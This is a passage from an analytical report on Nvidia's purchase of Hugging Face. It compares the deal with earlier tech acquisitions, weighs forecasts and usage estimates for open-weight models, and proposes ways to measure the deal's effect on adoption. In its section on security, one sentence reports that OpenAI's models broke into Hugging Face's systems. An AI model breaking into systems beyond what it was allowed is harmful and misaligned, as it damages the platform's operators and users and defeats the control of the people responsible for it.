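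So far Nvidia appears to have kept its word. In April, *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) still described Slurm as open source and vendor-agnostic, with a major release every six months. But that is the developers' own presentation, and a regular release schedule doesn't show whether AMD's features arrive as soon as Nvidia's. Slurm's licence lets anyone fork it, but Nvidia employs most of the leading developers, so a fork would start with few of the people who understand the code best. AMD would have the same problem if it forked Transformers.

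The doubts about Slurm come partly from Nvidia's 2022 purchase of Bright Computing, which made software for managing computer clusters. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA’s Slurm Control Sparks AI Ecosystem Concerns* reports that some users said Bright's software then worked better on Nvidia's hardware than on other companies'. CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm’s Creator* reports that, of two Nvidia sales partners asked about SchedMD, one approved and the other was uneasy because of an earlier software purchase. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have published measurements of Bright's software before and after the sale, but they describe the kind of gradual favouritism that people fear on the Hub.

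### How the Hub compares

| Business | What the buyer sold that competed with it or its partners | How easily users could leave | Who could enforce the buyer's promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A little-used hosting service, a code editor and a cloud | Easily with their code, less easily with followers and discussions | Nobody |
| Red Hat | A cloud | With some work, because free near-copies existed | Nobody, apart from the terms of open-source licences |
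| Mellanox | Data-centre chips | Slowly, when they next replaced equipment | China, for at least six years |
| Arm | Chips | Over many years | Regulators, who opposed the deal instead |
| Run:ai | AI chips | Fairly easily | Nobody |
| SchedMD | AI chips and Run:ai's scheduler | With effort, by forking | Nobody, apart from the terms of Slurm's licence |
| Hugging Face | AI chips, its own models and a smaller software catalogue | Easily for AMD, with difficulty for small developers | Nobody so far |

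Nvidia already runs a catalogue of AI software called NGC, which the European Commission mentioned in its Mellanox decision. NGC is far smaller than the Hub, so Nvidia might merge it into the Hub. The more serious conflict of interest is over chips, because Nvidia would have a stronger motive for favouritism than Microsoft did with GitHub. Microsoft could earn a little more from Azure by favouring it on GitHub, but almost any computer can run the code stored there. Open-weight models need a lot of computing, so each popular model on the Hub adds to demand for accelerators from Nvidia or its rivals.

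The Hub falls between GitHub and Arm in how easily users can leave, but is much closer to GitHub. Enforcement is the same as it was for GitHub unless the Justice Department's questions lead to a decree. The length of any decree would matter a lot. If the Commission had required Microsoft to keep GitHub independent for six years, the term of China's conditions on the Mellanox deal, the requirement would have expired ten months before GitHub lost its separate management.

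### How much six cases can predict

In the five purchases that went through, no buyer is known to have shut its rivals out completely. That is somewhat reassuring, but five cases are too few to show that exclusion is rare. If each purchase independently had the same chance *p* of ending in complete exclusion, the chance of seeing none in five would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 45%. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, these five cases can't rule out that exclusion happens more than four times in ten. The evidence is weaker still because Nvidia has owned SchedMD for less than a year.

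The five aren't a random sample either. Regulators opposed the Arm purchase because they thought it dangerous, so nobody will know how Nvidia would have treated Arm's customers. The remaining deals are ones that officials expected to be fairly harmless or tried to make so. The record would also look worse if it included Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems in January 2010. By August, Oracle had stopped releasing new source code for Sun's operating system, OpenSolaris.

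Shutting rivals out entirely is the easiest behaviour to count, but it is also what Nvidia is least likely to do. Nobody has consistently measured whether the buyers in these purchases gradually favoured their own products, so we can't tell from them how common that is.

The cases are more useful for predicting when trouble might come. A year after Microsoft took over, GitHub had more users and free private repositories, and its chief executive still ran it separately. The deleted exploit, Copilot, the end of Atom and the loss of separate management all came more than two years after the purchase closed. Red Hat cut CentOS short 17 months after being bought, and restricted access to its source code after almost four years. If Nvidia completes its purchase next spring and follows the same pattern, the check that Inside the Suits plans for a year after closing would probably find the promises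 intact. The more revealing tests would come between autumn 2028 and 2034.

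## Whether the deal will speed the adoption of open-weight models

Clément Delangue wants Hugging Face to grow under Nvidia from 18 million users now to 100 million AI builders within a few years, Forlini reports. The Hub would have to grow by 77% a year to get there in three years, or by 41% a year to get there in five. GitHub's user count grew by about 29% a year both before and after Microsoft bought it, and at that rate the Hub would take almost seven years.

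Delangue didn't say what counts as a builder. Some accounts are idle, so more accounts wouldn't necessarily mean more use of open-weight models. A hospital whose 4,000 staff use an open-weight model every day might have one account, or none if it got the model from Amazon. Nvidia could therefore make the Hub much bigger and barely change how many people rely on open-weight models.

### What the forecasters expect

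Most of the other forecasts appeared soon after the announcement. They include Constellation Research's *Nvidia’s $12.93 billion Hugging Face acquisition validates open weight models* (2026) and Morningstar's investor note *Nvidia*. *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Deal Will Aid Enterprise AI Push* (Martin, 2026) reports the views of companies that resell Nvidia's systems.

| Forecaster | What would rise | By when | Why | Interest in the outcome |
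|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | AI builders, to 100 million | Within a few years | Nvidia's support | Is selling the company to Nvidia |
| Constellation Research | The AI market beyond the leading closed laboratories | No date | Companies get a broad choice of open models to adapt | Sells advice to technology buyers and sellers |
| Nick Patience, Futurum, in CIO Dive | The Hub's prominence | No date | Nvidia's resources | Sells research to technology companies |
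| Morningstar | Use of open models generally | No date | Nvidia supports and enlarges the Hub | Rates Nvidia's shares for investors |
| Melissa Otto, S&P Global, in Axios | Adoption of open-source AI | No date | Hugging Face gets the money it needs to grow | Sells financial data and research |
| C.R. Howdyshell, Advizex, in Martin | Adoption by large companies | No date | Nvidia can move quickly | Resells Nvidia's systems |

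Only Delangue gave a number, and he gave it as a goal. Constellation offered its prediction only as a possible reading of Nvidia's motives. Open-weight models were already spreading before the deal, so predictions of wider use will probably come true whether or not Nvidia contributes. Morningstar called the deal immaterial to Nvidia's results and kept its fair value estimate at $310 a share, so it doesn't seem to expect adoption to rise enough to affect Nvidia's profits.

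The resellers were more specific about what customers want. Andy Lin of Mark III Systems in Houston said most large companies want their own central system for running open models, as an alternative to closed ones that cost more and raise questions about who owns the data. Christopher Cyr of Sterling Computers said a customer that uses 40 million tokens could run 30 million through an open model on its own machines and buy the other 10 million from a lab that sells closed models. Resellers talk to corporate customers regularly, so they probably know more about what those customers want than stock analysts do. But they also earn money when a customer buys machines instead of renting a closed model.

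Ynetnews forecast that demand for small open models could rise sharply if companies use an expensive model to plan and cheap ones for the routine steps. A chatbot might call a model once to answer a question, while an AI agent might make hundreds or thousands of calls to finish a task. The forecast doesn't depend on who owns the Hub.

### How much people use open-weight models now

Estimates of how much open-weight models are used vary widely. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an undated post on an investor's blog, reports that they handled 69.1% of tokens on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to models from many companies. That figure counts only models that could be classified as open or closed. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had put the share at about a third. But Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in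 *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that open models accounted for 11% of large companies' use, down from 19% a year earlier.

Investors produced or helped produce all three figures, and the value of their holdings may depend on how widely open models are adopted, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenRouter's users can compare prices every day and switch models in seconds, while a bank with a three-year cloud contract may never use the service. Counting tokens also gives heavy weight to cheap, repetitive work. If an open model's tokens cost a tenth as much as a closed model's, a 69.1% share of tokens would be about 18% of spending.

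Independent researchers haven't settled whether the deal will speed adoption because they can't see most of the use of open-weight models. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in November that the most valuable parts of the open-model economy run on private infrastructure.

Many companies have made little progress with AI of any kind. Forlini cites a Gartner survey in which 22% of organisations had successfully deployed AI across several divisions. The other 78% may have problems with data, staff or budgets that a better model-hosting site wouldn't solve.

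### What open models offer for the price

The capability gap is also hard to express as a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expected open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up", but warned that one overall score doesn't show which abilities they have caught up on. A company that wants a model to sort invoices, for example, may find no gap between open and closed models.

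Amazon's newest model, the open-weight Ergo, gives a rough idea of the trade-off between price and performance. Amazon released it on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

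Suppose a task costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, and a company has automatic tests that show whether the code works. It could send 100 tasks to Ergo for $10 and, if 35 failed, send those to Opus for $35. It would pay $45 instead of $100 and complete at least as many tasks as Opus would alone. The saving might be smaller, because the 35 tasks are probably harder and may cost more than $1 each. A law firm would save even less if a lawyer had to read every answer to find the bad ones.

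The best open models are still Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. In November Lambert called Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, the best Western open-weight model in a while, but placed it far behind Kimi. Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). These developers all released their models before Nvidia owned the Hub.

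### Whether the Hub was holding adoption back

Nvidia's spending on the Hub would speed adoption only if the Hub's shortcomings were keeping people from using open models. They were a nuisance for some of the heaviest users. In August, Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data as well as its weights, announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes. Hugging Face also exempted Ai2's traffic from the usual rate limits so that people could download its largest datasets at full speed.

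Before it agreed to be sold, Hugging Face was already paying to store two petabytes of data for one laboratory, which costs about $480,000 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Doing the same for 310 laboratories would use up its entire revenue. Nvidia could easily pay for that, and researchers who share very large datasets would benefit most. A company that wants one 16-gigabyte model would benefit less, because it can already download the model for free in a few minutes.

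Better security and evaluation tools could matter more to large companies. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and a bank's security team may reasonably want proof of where a model came from before installing it. But Patience told CIO Dive that just under 30% of large companies get models through a hub or marketplace, and that most go straight to a cloud or AI provider. If better vetting persuaded one in ten of those hub users to adopt an open model they would otherwise have rejected, that would be about 3% of large companies. The effect could be larger because cloud companies also take models from the Hub. Better vetting is the most plausible way for the purchase itself to raise adoption, since the Hub's owner can test models where people choose them.

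Easier deployment is a weaker reason to expect the deal to speed adoption. Lin said many companies still struggle to run an AI system that hundreds of employees use at once. He hopes the Hub and NGC, Nvidia's software catalogue, will together make open models easier to install. Nvidia's engineers could help a great deal, but they could publish tested, ready-to-run packages of popular models without Nvidia owning Hugging Face.

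Nvidia's name might reassure a cautious board about some open-weight models, but probably not about the Chinese ones, which worry boards most. A director at a large systems integrator, speaking anonymously to Martin, said most customers don't want to adopt a Chinese model widely and then have to stop halfway through a trial because the board finds out. Nvidia can't promise those customers that the US government won't restrict the model next year.

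### What Nvidia is spending on open models

Nvidia could probably speed adoption more by paying for better models than by improving Hugging Face's website. It has a lasting reason to fund them because it depends on a few large customers. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, told Axios that by his estimate, seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia develops its own Nemotron models, has invested $800 million in Reflection AI, and has made a deal with Poolside, a start-up whose Laguna model was meant to be a Western alternative to DeepSeek and Qwen. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, Nvidia is paying $6 billion to license the software Poolside used to build its models, offering jobs to 109 Poolside employees, and investing another $1 billion in the company.

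Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion to investors, not spend it on new training runs. The start-up stopped building frontier models after it failed to raise $2 billion in a six-week window for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips. Whether the deal produces better open models now depends mostly on what the new employees do at Nvidia, which is working towards its own trillion-parameter model. The deal would also leave one fewer independent company trying to compete with the Chinese laboratories.

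Poolside told its investors that it needed data-centre space and computing contracts as well as money. Nvidia can help with that more than an ordinary investor can, because it decides which customers get its chips. But it can give chips or cash to open-model developers whether or not it buys Hugging Face, so models it would have paid for anyway shouldn't be credited to the purchase.

### What could slow adoption

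Huang's resignation as chief executive led several people to predict that this money would stop. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, an essay dated 14 November, Lambert (2026) described Huang's support for open models as one of his more ambitious personal bets and wrote that the funding would "very likely dry up". Lambert thought Nvidia still had a financial interest in open models, but that its managers would be too busy delivering chips and preventing further departures to take such risks.

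Lambert also described problems that Huang couldn't have solved by staying. Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much computing capacity that smaller companies selling access to open models struggle to get chips. Because few sellers can expand, they face little pressure to cut prices, so a free model can still be expensive to use. Larger closed laboratories can then win by running their own models more efficiently.

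This chip shortage limits how much the Hub can speed adoption. If a company selling open-model inference can't get more chips, sending it twice as many visitors may only lengthen its queue. Nvidia would help more by supplying that company with chips than by improving its page on the Hub.

Talent is scarce too. Lambert quoted Dylan Patel, chief executive of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that most of the best people work at a few large laboratories and that a few billion dollars wouldn't guarantee a better model than Kimi. Lambert's biggest near-term worry was hasty regulation, perhaps after a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model. He has a professional stake in open models, but his argument is more useful than most of the optimistic forecasts because he explains what would have to go wrong.

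The Financial Times reached a similar conclusion a few days later, in a report that Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes at length. The newspaper listed four deals still under discussion or awaiting completion: investments in Thinking Machines Lab and Groq, a possible partnership with Reflection AI, and the purchase of Hugging Face. A venture capitalist who had invested alongside Nvidia feared "a much more concentrated world of model providers". Another industry figure expected open models to survive but progress more slowly. The newspaper didn't name these people, and some work for laboratories that would gain if open models faltered.

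Elon Musk wrote on X that many of Huang's deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and predicted that Nvidia would lose some of them. He may have been right about deals still under discussion. Hugging Face had already signed an agreement, so its sale was less likely to fall through than the investments that might give it better models to host.

Huang's return removes the main reason to expect Nvidia's funding to end, but chips and researchers are still as scarce. He may also be less free to oppose regulation than he was in the summer. In July he used his first post on X to share the open letter against restricting open models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). When the board reinstated him, it said that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to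 work’*). Because he needed that reassurance from officials, he has a reason to avoid quarrelling with them.

His testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December was accordingly careful. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, named open models as one of his three principles for American leadership in AI and said they help researchers examine and improve its safety. He then told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is "to comply fully". His caution isn't surprising, since he was there largely to answer questions about chip smuggling, but Lambert had been counting on him to argue with people who want restrictions.

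Users' distrust of Nvidia could also slow adoption, though probably less than a shortage of chips would. Morningstar thinks model developers are unlikely to leave the Hub unless Nvidia clumsily favours itself. If they did leave, people could still get their models from another site. Patience thinks corporate customers might gradually lose negotiating power as Nvidia supplies more of what they need. A company that switched to open models to avoid depending on OpenAI would gain less if it ended up depending on Nvidia instead.

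### How to tell whether the deal made a difference

The OpenRouter figures suggest that open models' share of use roughly doubled in about a year without the purchase, so a rise after the sale wouldn't show that Nvidia caused it. Testing the deal's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, starting with a baseline from before people knew about the deal.

Business Insider began reporting takeover interest on 22 August, so the baseline should end the day before. Researchers would also need to separate people's reactions to the news from the effects of Nvidia's ownership.

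| Period | What a change in growth might reflect |
|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 to 21 August 2026 | The existing trend, which serves as the baseline |
| 22 August 2026 to closing | Reactions to the news, since Nvidia can't yet run the Hub |
| The first year after closing | Early spending on storage, security and evaluation |
| The second to seventh years after closing | Slower changes to prices, management or the treatment of rivals |

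Even with the right dates, a change in adoption could have causes other than the deal. Forlini's newsletter of 3 September also covered OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, a new Gemini model from Google, and ChatGPT's second outage in three days, while Claude and Grok were also failing. A developer who installed an open model that afternoon may have been responding to the outages rather than the deal. OpenRouter's data for the same period is hard to interpret because Stripe had recently bought the company for more than $7 billion, as Fortune noted, and the new owner may attract different customers.

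A comparison group would help. Researchers could survey companies that get models through a hub and companies that buy directly from cloud or AI providers, then compare how much each group's use of open models grew:

Estimated effect = (*H*₂ − *H*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

The deal's effect on adoption can be estimated as (*H*₂ − *H*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁), where *H* is the open-weight share of AI work at companies that use a hub, *C* is the share at other companies, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after closing. If *H* rose from 20% to 32% and *C* from 10% to 18%, the estimate would be 12 − 8, or 4 percentage points.

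This comparison works only if hub users and the other group would have grown by the same number of points without the deal. Researchers can check whether the two groups grew equally in the baseline year. If hub users were already gaining 4 points more than the others, the purchase probably added nothing. The method could also miss some of the benefit, because cloud companies that copy models from the Hub would pass on any improvements to their own customers.

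Hugging Face could run a better test itself. It could give new security and evaluation tools to 2,000 randomly chosen companies that use the Hub, six months before the rest. It would then ask those companies and another 2,000 how much of their AI work runs on open-weight models. The test would randomize companies rather than models because tools applied to only some models might just draw users away from the others. It couldn't measure the effect of Nvidia's funding, since any better open model the funding paid for would be available to both groups at the same time.
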